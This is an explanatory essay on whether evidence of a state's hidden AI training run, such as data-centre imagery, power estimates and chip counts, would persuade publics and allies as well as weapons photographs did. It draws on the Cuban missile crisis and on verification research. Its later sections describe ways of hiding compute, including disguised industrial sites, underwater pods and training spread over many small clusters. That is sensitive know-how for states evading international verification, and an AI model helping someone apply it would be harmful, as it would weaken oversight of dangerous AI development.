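# Why evidence of covert AI compute may persuade less than weapons imagery

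## What would a government be showing if it exposed a secret AI project?

Governments sometimes publish secret intelligence to show that a rival is building something it has hidden or denied. Officials call this disclosure, and the famous cases concern weapons. Future disclosures may concern advanced artificial intelligence. A state building it secretly would need a great many specialised chips, a building to hold them and electricity to run them, all of which a foreign intelligence service might be able to detect.

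An official exposing a secret weapons program can show a photograph of a missile on its launcher, while one exposing a secret AI project might have a picture of a long grey building with rows of fans on the roof, next to a slide that reads "about 130 megawatts, about 100,000 chips". Whether the slide would persuade fewer people than the photograph, and whether it should, depends on what each can establish.

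The slide is invented, but the technology it shows is real. The building is a data centre, a warehouse of computers with its own power supply and cooling. An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, performs roughly 10¹⁵ of them a second, and analysts compare sites by converting their chips into "H100-equivalents". A training run produces an AI model through weeks or months of calculation on many such chips. The model starts as a huge table of more or less random numbers, and the run adjusts them until the model predicts its training data well. Compute means processing power, and the size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

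On the slide, 130 megawatts spread over 100,000 chips comes to 1.3 kilowatts a chip, cooling included. Suppose all of them were H100s and worked on one model for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 35 per cent of top speed:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That would be a very large training run. But the slide gives only the first number in that calculation. Nobody can tell from an electricity estimate how long the chips ran or whether they all worked on the same thing.

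*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of an AI data company, gives the fullest argument for why states might fear a rival's attempt to build an AI far beyond human ability. It argues that the rival may gain weapons and an economy that nobody can match if it keeps control of the AI, and that everyone is in danger if it loses control. The paper treats compute as the best single indicator of how far a project has got, citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has also voiced concern about AI, writing in September 2026 that leaps in machine learning were "directly threatening our political security", according to Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*.

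### Disclosure as pressure

A government that finds such a project can keep quiet, negotiate, sabotage it or publish what it knows. Publishing takes few resources and stops short of an attack, but its effect depends entirely on how others react. The largest recent attempt came before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the United States released secret findings about Russian military operations, cyberattacks and staged pretexts faster than it ever had. Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, calls this a "prebuttal", an effort to get ahead of Russia's version of events, but thought it too early to say whether it had worked.

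A government accusing another of running a secret AI project would need to influence several audiences at once. Its own public would have to believe the charge, since sanctions cost money and a confrontation carries risk. Allies would have to believe it firmly enough to join the sanctions and sometimes to act on their own territory, because the chips may be in a third country. The accuser would also hope to make officials in the accused state doubt that their secrecy still holds, and make scientists there doubt that the project is worth it.

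Publics and allies need proof that the project exists, but the leaders of the accused state already know whether it does. One accurate detail is enough to show them that someone else knows too. Harrington allows that Putin may have been the main intended recipient of the American releases.

They also remember earlier claims. Harrington gives the example of an American warning that Russia was about to release a fake video as a pretext for war. If no video appears, either the intelligence was wrong or the warning made Russia drop the plan, and outsiders cannot tell which. Exposing a training run creates the same problem, because the accused state could stop or move the run, and the accuser could then point only to a building full of computers doing something ordinary.

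### Four claims, and what a picture can do for each

A government making the accusation has to establish four claims: the hardware exists, it is used to train advanced AI, the project is the secret one alleged, and the result is dangerous. Accusations about weapons involve equivalent claims, but a photograph supports some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Missile on a launcher | Nuclear reactor | Training run |
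|---|---|---|---|
| The hardware exists | The picture shows it | The picture shows the building | The picture shows a building, fans and power lines; the chips are indoors |
| It serves the alleged purpose | Close to settled: the object is a weapon | Open: reactors also make electricity and serve research | Out of sight: the same chips can run a chatbot |
| The project is the hidden one alleged | Settled if the owner denied having missiles there | Settled if the state owed inspectors a declaration and made none | Out of sight: a secret run can occupy part of a known commercial site |
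| The result is dangerous | The audience knows this already | An expert has to explain the route from reactor to bomb | An expert has to forecast what an unfinished model will do |

A photograph of a missile is persuasive in large part because viewers already know what missiles are for, even though the picture does not show which warhead the missile carries or whether anyone means to fire it. A reactor is a closer comparison for AI. People can recognise one, but it also has an innocent use, so the argument quickly moves from the picture to the owner's purposes.

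Even unmistakable military hardware can leave its purpose in doubt. By November 2021, evidence of Russia's build-up on the Ukrainian border was mounting, but an unnamed European diplomat quoted by Harrington still saw no intention on Putin's part to use it. The diplomat knew the build-up was military, whereas someone looking at a data centre would also be unsure what the equipment does.

A government may also be unwilling to release its best evidence. In 1962 the United States could publish its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba partly because Moscow already knew about the U-2 spy plane that took them. It could not mention Oleg Penkovsky, the Soviet officer who was also supplying intelligence to Washington and London. In an AI case, the best proof that a site trains a secret model would probably be an engineer's testimony, an intercepted message or a stolen file, all of which intelligence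 services guard closely. A government can publish a power estimate because it reveals so little about secret sources. The public may well see a weaker case than the one that convinced the government, and will have to take the rest on trust.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Disclosure matters more if states are prepared to act on it, as Hendrycks and his co-authors think they are. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side dared to strike first. They argue that no great power can accept a rival's monopoly on vastly superior AI, and that each can damage the other's project fairly easily. Each therefore expects sabotage if it tries to race ahead, which deters it from trying.

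The sabotage escalates from espionage to covert tampering with a training run, then to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Public exposure would fit between espionage and covert tampering. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that only serve consumers, and they suggest that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections.

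All of this assumes that rivals can see the activity they are meant to react to. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) disputes that on four grounds. First, chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress because better algorithms can substitute for them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Second, progress may come in bursts too quick for monitoring to catch. Third, the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Fourth, spying to monitor a rival looks the same as spying to steal from it, so monitoring raises tension.

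A government can then overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In the essay's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when the chips are for a national cloud-computing service. In the opposite error, American agencies miss a new model design and respond too late.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of smarter-than-human AI, argues that the case for inspections is circular. A state is supposed to threaten sabotage when its rival crosses a line, such as handing AI research over entirely to AI systems. It needs inspections to see whether the rival has crossed that line, but it is supposed to get the inspections by making the threat. MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at the concentration of chips in data centres, which outsiders can monitor.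 If states had agreed that an undeclared site above a certain size was itself a violation, evidence of hardware would be most of what an accuser would need. No such agreement exists, so the accuser's evidence also has to support a claim about the site's purpose.

The two camps disagree less than it seems. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. Even if they are right, finding a data centre shows only that the hardware exists, and their critics' doubts are mostly about what happens inside.

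A state that was certain of its intelligence could sabotage a project covertly without explaining itself to anyone. It has to persuade others once its action is visible or requires their help. A government that bombed a data centre because of a power estimate would have to justify to its allies an attack on what looked like civilian property, and one that wanted sanctions would need its allies' customs officers and banks to enforce them. A demand for inspections also looks like a pretext if the accuser cannot show its grounds. MAIM depends on persuasion to some extent too, since its proponents want the readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that no one misreads an attack and escalates.

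### Weak effect and weak proof

Suppose a government shows its slide and most people are unmoved. One explanation, called weak effect, is that people respond to megawatts and chip counts less than they should because the figures are abstract. The other, called weak proof, is that the slide proves little and people have noticed.

A little arithmetic separates them. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. Multiply the odds someone gave the accusation beforehand by this ratio, and the result is the odds they should give it afterwards. Take an ally who starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the accusation is true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Say that a site like the one on the slide would turn up 90 per cent of the time if the rival had a covert AI project and 30 per cent of the time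 if it had only ordinary commercial ambitions. The ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 9, and the ally should now believe the accusation at 25 per cent. A photograph of a missile where the rival had denied having any might carry a ratio of 100, which takes the same ally to about 92 per cent. (All these figures are made up; only the method matters.)

The ally at 25 per cent has reasoned correctly and still thinks the accusation is probably false. Another ally, who saw the slide and stayed at 10 per cent, has underrated it. They look identical from outside because neither will vote for sanctions. Better graphics and a good speaker might move the second ally, but the first needs more evidence, and if a good speaker moves him without it, he has been misled.

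Abstract evidence can also be believed too readily. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans judge China's AI progress less by test results, which consistently put Chinese models behind, than by a sense of threat, and that this anxiety leads them to overreact to selective evidence that confirms it. If she is right, a chip count could alarm Washington well beyond what it proves, while the same evidence could leave a less anxious government unmoved.

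### No government has yet done it

As of 4 December 2026, there were no public reports of a government exposing a hidden training run for one of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. The nearest case came on 22 July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying capabilities from an American model. According to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, he also accused it of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He presented the acquisition as fact but the training only as likely. In February, an unnamed American official had said that DeepSeek trained its latest model on export-controlled Nvidia chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew, according to The Straits Times' *China’s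 DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

The officials alleged that there was hidden hardware behind the two companies' models, but neither company was hiding the model itself. Moonshot had unveiled its model days before the accusation, and DeepSeek was about to release one. Other American accusations that year were not about secret models either. *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* (Johnson, 2026) describes a September advisory from three security agencies about Chinese firms copying American models through mass queries. The five public findings in a November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) deal with models that anyone can download, though the report also has a classified annex.

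The most detailed technical evidence came from outside government. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November, examined models that Chinese companies had released and found traces of the restricted chips used to generate their initial weights. Will DePue, who wrote the paper, says this supports, but does not prove, the inference that the same kind of chip did the training, and does not show where the chips were. His best estimates are that the training runs each used roughly 500 to 3,000 chips for two to three months, so the 100,000-chip site on the slide would have room for more than thirty of the largest. A run of that size would be hard to notice in an ordinary commercial data centre. The method also requires a published model, and a state that kept its project secret would not publish one.

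## What can outsiders see, measure and count at a hidden AI site?

When a state keeps its AI model secret, outsiders can still study the building, and large data centres are easy to photograph. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes annotated satellite pictures of AI data centres and estimates the power, chips and cost of each. Its database covers 96 sites, which together can draw 19.6 gigawatts, more than New York City's peak demand of 11. The database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites that held about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 45 per cent as of 6 November 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78.

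An AI project has physical parts that can be photographed, but a photograph does not show a training run. Even someone who walked in and photographed the server racks would not know whether they were training a model or answering customers' questions.

Epoch AI's record is also weaker evidence about hidden sites than it looks, because hardly any of the sites it found were being hidden. Its researchers usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, and then look for it in overhead images. For example, they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, so they knew which county to search. They checked images of it for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite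 photographs are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, partly because the buildings can look too generic.

### Construction

Outsiders can learn most while the building is going up. Free pictures from the European satellite Sentinel-2, with pixels ten metres across, can show land clearing and new roofs. Until the roof is on, sharper commercial pictures also show the foundations, from which an analyst can sometimes estimate how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

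The Federation of American Scientists tested the method on a data centre with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, which the company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. A picture from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and long stretches of bare ground at the eastern end. It was taken 18 days before the announcement, so it doesn't quite disprove the claim on its own, but later pictures show the steel only nearing completion around August. The federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in its April announcement it moved the first phase to December 2026.

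Photographs showed that a company had exaggerated its construction progress, and an intelligence agency could use photographs to expose a government's exaggeration in the same way. But pictures of construction only indirectly support the claim that the hardware exists, since they show a place to put chips rather than the chips themselves.

### From fans to chips

A working data centre has to get rid of its heat, usually through equipment on the roof or beside the walls. This cooling equipment is Epoch AI's main clue. Its researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that Epoch uses the cooling to estimate a site's power, and the power to estimate its compute and cost.

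The analyst first identifies the type of cooling unit, then counts the units and their fans and measures the fans' diameter and the units' floor area. Epoch AI has compared these features with capacity in the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so it can estimate how much heat each unit removes. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity used by the servers, storage and network. The overhead accounts for the additional heat from lights and power supplies. The power of the whole facility is IT power multiplied by a further factor, normally 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

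At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used its model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts of cooling under standard conversions.

Next come the chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

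The overheads are the power used by the rest of the server and the network. With them included, a chip rated at 1 kilowatt in one of Nvidia's GB200 racks needs about 1.74 kilowatts of IT power. The site's capacity in H100-equivalents is the number of chips times the speed of each, divided by the speed of an H100.

Manufacturers' specifications allow the true cooling capacity to be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not found errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true capacity, its estimates were almost perfect. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 per cent of the time. For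 an estimate of 130 megawatts, that means a true value between 93 and 182 megawatts.

These error figures may be somewhat too low, because the largest error was bigger before Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data. Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another can also make an estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's cooling-tower model gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, and Epoch AI later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

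Estimating chips from megawatts adds another uncertainty, because newer chips do more calculation with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes a site close to the one on the slide, with 133 megawatts of IT power and 151,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that another site in the database had more power, 158 megawatts, but only 88,000 H100-equivalents. The largest site by power, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, ranks third by compute.

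Analysts rarely know which chips a site contains. Unless a company has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from who owns the hardware and what that owner was buying a quarter earlier, and both facts may be unavailable for a secret project. Analysts often estimate the number of chips by dividing the site's estimated power by the power each chip needs, and Epoch AI labels such entries "Estimate". A government that displayed "130 megawatts" and "100,000 chips" side by side might seem to have two pieces of evidence when the chip count was calculated from the power estimate.

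### Electrical equipment and heat

Substations and generators provide a separate check on a site's power. American operators need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the permits usually list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Epoch AI had six estimates for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from sources including permits, company reports and its own models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

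The Federation of American Scientists' other case study was Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published a satellite picture that marked one substation as 8 megawatts and a planned one as 150. A third, unlabelled, was about the same size as the planned one, so the Federation inferred that it too would supply about 150. The utility later said that xAI had asked for another 150 megawatts, which fitted this estimate well. Epoch AI's calculations for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300.

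The Memphis pictures also showed that xAI had broken the rules. In 2024, xAI got permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 there were 35 on the site. The proof came from a flight made for the purpose, though the study argues that the turbines could also have been counted from satellite pictures. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October shows 12.

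The photographs from Ajman contradicted a press release, and those from Memphis a permit. A secret site has no such document to check photographs against, which is one reason treaty proposals rely on declarations and inspections. The Memphis permit also set a limit on turbines, so nobody had to prove what the electricity was for.

Thermal pictures can show whether a site is switched on. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared as especially promising for finding concealed data centres, because their heat is hard to mask. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can resolve details 3.5 metres across. Epoch AI sometimes uses drones, but a foreign government could hardly fly them over a rival's territory. Ordinary photographs of Eagle Mountain showed cars at the entrances and coloured smears on the fans, which meant the fans were turning.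 Such evidence strengthens the claim that working hardware exists, but it doesn't show what the hardware is used for, since chips serving ordinary customers also give off heat.

Electricity records would be better still, if outsiders could get them. Data centres draw a large, steady load, whereas demand in most commercial buildings falls after hours. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, Existential Risk Observatory, 2026) lists many other facilities with the same pattern, including smelters, paper mills and chip factories. Cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States alone has 137 identified mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. The records also belong to utilities, which in a rival state have no reason to share them.

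A good measurement of a site's energy use would show roughly how much computation it had done, but not what it had computed. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), think that identifying a chip's workload from its power use is probably difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the observer. They say it could work if inspectors had temporary access to the code, but an outside accuser has no such access.

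### Sales records and people

An accuser can also trace the chips before looking for the building. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so sales and customs records show fairly well where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. They treat this number, which is ten times the one on the slide, as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

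Such records are good evidence that hardware exists. They may also help show that it belongs to the alleged covert project, if they lead to a military institute or a front company. But owners often rent chips to someone else. Even among the 96 sites in its own database, Epoch AI can name an owner for 86 and a user for only 71, and it marks each name as confident, likely or speculative.

People who work at a site can tell investigators what the chips are doing. An engineer could explain what the model is for, how long the run has lasted and what the early tests found, which bears on all four claims. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective because they can check many kinds of statement. But a small site employs fewer people who might talk, and the accuser may have to keep what they reveal secret, as Washington did with Penkovsky's evidence.

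### How large was the training run?

To argue that the model is dangerous, an accuser would want to know how much compute went into it. The estimate for the slide left out one factor, the share of the site used for training:

total FLOP = chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds × share of the site used for training

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' top speed that the run achieves. If we still assume that all of the slide's 100,000 H100s work on one run for 90 days, raising utilisation from 35 to 40 per cent brings the total to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

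Each of those inputs could be wrong. The power estimate could be too high or too low by Epoch AI's factor of 1.4. The spread between Eagle Mountain and the less efficient site suggests that 130 megawatts could support about 70,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips are actual H100s, 100,000 is a little high. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) that 100,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts.

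The length of a training run has an economic limit, because a developer who waits can start later with better chips, better software and more money, and still finish ahead. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives the longest sensible run as one year divided by the sum of the growth rates of these three inputs. Each year, computation per dollar currently grows by a factor of 1.37, training efficiency by a factor of 3 and spending by a factor of 3.5. The natural logarithms of these factors add up to about 2.7, so the limit is roughly 135 days. The table's lower limit of 45 days is an assumption, as are its ranges for utilisation and for the share of the site used for the run. That share could be small because companies also use their data centres to run experiments and serve customers.

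| Input | Starting value | Illustrative range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 130 MW | 93–182 MW | 2.0 |
| H100-equivalents on 130 MW | 100,000 | 70,000–150,000 | 2.1 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30–50% | 1.7 |
| Duration | 90 days | 45–135 days | 3 |
| Share used for training | 100% | 10–100% | 10 |

The estimate for the run ranges from about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with all five inputs at their lowest to 1.2 × 10²⁷ with all five at their highest, about 200 times as much. All five are very unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so a fairer method is to vary each input independently, treating every point in its range as equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The middle 90 per cent of results then runs from about 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still a factor of 14.

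Rahman cites estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for its successor GPT-5. The hidden run could be about the size of GPT-4's or more than four times the size of GPT-5's. California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the hidden run could be above or below that threshold.

The original answer of 3 × 10²⁶ is at the top of the likely range because it assumed that the whole site was working on one model. An accuser who leaves that assumption unstated will nearly always be exaggerating. Better pictures would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the share of the site used for training and the length of the run. Knowing the power exactly would only reduce the uncertainty from a factor of 14 to a factor of between 12 and 13.

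### What concealment changes

Small sites are hard to find even when the owner builds in the open. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can detect sites down to around 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on a classifier, a program that sorts satellite pictures, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that looks oddly large for such a small building. A site a tenth of that size can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

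Koopmanschap and Barten also think that a state actively hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might avoid detection, though this would be difficult at the upper end. Rahman, like Hendrycks and his co-authors, is more confident that a frontier-scale data centre is too big and uses too much power to hide. But Rahman relies on Epoch AI's database, which mostly shows that people can find data centres nobody has disguised, so Koopmanschap and Barten's caution seems better founded.

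An ordinary industrial building is probably the easiest disguise. As Teague and colleagues note, the equipment can arrive in normal shipments, and workers coming and going raise no suspicion. The site would still use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, but so do ordinary industrial plants such as smelters. An underground site in a mine could have its own power supply, and the digging would look like mining. Both may be easier to detect in operation than an underwater site, but building them attracts much less attention.

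Underwater data centres already exist on a small scale. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander has a commercial one off Hainan. Teague and colleagues calculate that a state would need 75 to 100 sealed pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed, to hold 100,000 H100-equivalents. At about 35 metres deep in open coastal water, the current would normally carry away the heat before satellites could distinguish it from natural variation. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to detect them. Ships and wind farms also hum at these frequencies.

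Building the underwater site would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cable, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables the site would need. Anyone can in principle track these ships. The site would also be hard to maintain, because many common faults need someone to unplug or clean a part by hand. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site would make sense only for a state that cared more about secrecy than cost.

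A data centre at the bottom of the sea or down a mine is harder to find than a grey building beside a motorway, but finding one would be far better evidence of a covert AI project, because an ordinary business has little reason to put 100,000 chips there. The evidence would not be conclusive, since a company using illegally diverted chips would also want to hide them, even if it only ran chatbots.

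This does not apply when a state splits the work between many small, unremarkable sites. Chips in a training run normally exchange data constantly, which is why developers put them in one building. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of the changes. Rahman simulated this with no more than 16 H100-equivalents at each site and internet connections of 100 megabits a second, slower than the average American household's download speed. In the simulation, 34 such sites with 544 chips in total could carry out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under two years, using about $31 million of hardware. Far more chips than that already have unknown owners.

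Larger runs get expensive quickly. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion, and the model would be only as good as one trained efficiently in a single data centre with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The state would use about 75,000 H100s for up to two years to get a third of the FLOP that the slide's 100,000 could deliver in 90 days. These results are also extrapolated a long way from the largest real run of this kind that Rahman cites, which used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 200 times less than 10²⁶. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if the methods keep improving.

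The chips remain the best lead. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a catastrophically dangerous model would still need a large amount of compute in total, even if it came from many small clusters. Splitting up the work also wastes some compute, so the state has to buy more chips than it would for a single site, and someone could notice each purchase. Searching for the sites is much less promising. An investigator who found one would see a few servers on an ordinary internet connection, and Rahman doubts that even a regulator could reliably prove they belonged to anything larger.

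## How much did photographs persuade in past weapons cases?

In October 1962, CIA analysts told the White House that spy-plane pictures of Cuba showed a base for nuclear missiles. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, studied the pictures and saw a field cleared for a farm, or perhaps the basement of a house. "I, for one, had to take their word for it," he said, according to The Digital Journalist's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962*. PhotoQuotations' *Robert Kennedy* quotes him recalling his relief that nearly everyone else at the meeting, including the president, had seen much the same. A few days later, after more building work, the president thought the site looked like a football field.

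The pictures of Soviet missile sites in Cuba are probably the most famous weapons photographs ever published, yet the officials who had to act on them could not interpret them. If that is typical, an official who shows a picture of a missile site is asking for almost as much trust as one who presents a count of a data center's cooling fans. The United States also used pictures to accuse Iraq in 2003 and Syria in 2008. Its analysts were right about Cuba and Syria and wrong about Iraq, so the three cases allow some comparison of how persuasive the pictures were with how much they proved.

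### Cuba, 1962

For two months before the photographs, other kinds of evidence persuaded hardly anyone in Washington. John McCone, the director of the CIA, raised the possibility of offensive missiles in Cuba at four meetings in August, two of them with the president. His colleagues put his warnings down to hard-line anti-communism, according to Holland (2005) in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*. On 10 October, Senator Kenneth Keating claimed that Cuba had six missile bases, but he refused to give McCone any details. According to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, many in Kennedy's cabinet were more inclined to dismiss Keating's claims because they were partisan. Cuban refugees also reported missiles, but their earlier reports had been false, so analysts ignored the new ones, a few of which were true (Clark 2021).

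On 14 October 1962, a U-2 crossed Cuba in six minutes and took 928 pictures. By late the next afternoon, the analysts were sure enough of what they saw to alert CIA headquarters. Arthur Lundahl, who ran the photographic centre, told President Kennedy that he was as sure as "a photointerpreter can be sure of anything". Kennedy accepted the reading after someone reminded him how accurate earlier ones had been.

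The photographs did in two days what McCone could not do in two months, but they first convinced the analysts, who then convinced the president. *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (Kent, 1972) explains that the analysts used sharp transparencies rather than paper prints, viewed them in pairs to get a three-dimensional image, and measured objects to a fraction of a foot. To an amateur, some of the objects looked like long tanks or oil trucks. The analysts knew that a farm would never have so many of them in that arrangement, and they could compare them with similar puzzles from other countries, some of which had only been solved with help from a completely different sort of information.

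Analysts also relied on inference to read later pictures. In one from 25 October, they saw tracks leading to a tent and inferred that it held a missile almost ready for use, according to *Photo Interpreters Recall Cuban Missile Crisis*. Analysts reason similarly when they estimate a data centre's power from its cooling units.

### The briefings abroad

Kennedy planned to announce the discovery on the evening of 22 October, and he wanted the main allied leaders to hear it from his envoys a few hours earlier. CIA officers accompanied the photographs. Some of their superiors worried that foreigners might not believe the pictures, so they asked the officers to record how each audience reacted. One of those officers, Sherman Kent, the chairman of the CIA's Board of National Estimates, later compiled the accounts in his essay. It is a rare record of how disclosed intelligence was received, though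 the people who wrote the accounts were also presenting the evidence, and statesmen may be too polite to call a visitor's photographs fake.

British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan glanced at the pictures for a few seconds and said that if President Kennedy was convinced, that was good enough for him. French President Charles de Gaulle told Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, that he needed no such evidence, because Kennedy would not have sent such an eminent man to misinform him. Acheson persuaded him to look anyway, and de Gaulle admired a shot of Soviet fighters on an airfield through a reading glass, but he had already accepted the story. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, looked through the whole set and was not at all surprised.

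On instructions from Washington, Kent showed the ambassadors on NATO's council no photographs, only a map of the cities the missiles could reach. They asked how well the missiles performed and how soon they would be ready, but nobody asked how the Americans knew. Kent concludes that these audiences were judging the credibility of Kennedy and his envoys, and that the pictures' credibility was never in question.

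Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, is the best example of a leader the pictures may have persuaded. He began the meeting worried and harassed, and wrote himself a note about how to present proof of the threat to the United Nations. Kent thinks the photographs dispelled Diefenbaker's doubts, since his mood lifted as he looked at them. But that evening, Diefenbaker told the Canadian parliament that an independent inspection was "the only sure way that the world can secure the facts". The next day he said he had not meant to question Kennedy's account. He may well have believed the pictures himself while doubting that they would convince everyone else.

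### The press asks for proof

Macmillan's private secretary had the same worry about the British public. He followed the CIA's briefer out of the room and urged him to make the evidence as convincing as possible. On Tuesday morning, after Kennedy's speech but before any pictures had appeared in Britain, almost all the newspapers were sceptical. They mentioned the coming American elections and past failures of American intelligence in Cuba.

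That afternoon, Chester Cooper, the CIA officer in London, showed journalists the photographs and gave them copies. He thought the journalists left "genuinely convinced". Both television channels showed the pictures that night, and Wednesday's papers were full of them.

This is the strongest evidence from Cuba that pictures persuade, because the press heard the same claim on Wednesday as on Tuesday. But it isn't a clean test, because the British foreign secretary had also strongly supported the United States in a speech, which the BBC illustrated with the photographs. Some journalists also still had doubts after the release. A senior British intelligence officer told the Americans that the press was muttering about forgeries and wondering whether the terrain was really Cuba. He asked for the exact locations, and for a picture of a missile "even if it were under canvas". The place names might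 have answered the question about the terrain, but the CIA had removed them from the pictures for security reasons.

In Paris, Kent briefed André Fontaine of *Le Monde*, who had just written that American intelligence services sometimes make mistakes. Kent began by admitting that neither of them had the expertise to tell whether the landscape was Cuban or what some of the weapons were. Fontaine said he was ready to believe him because Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, had complained the day before about American aircraft over Cuba. In his next article, Fontaine grudgingly accepted that the missiles were there. Although he had seen the photographs himself, the reasons he gave were that the British government and British journalists believed them and that Castro had denounced the flights.

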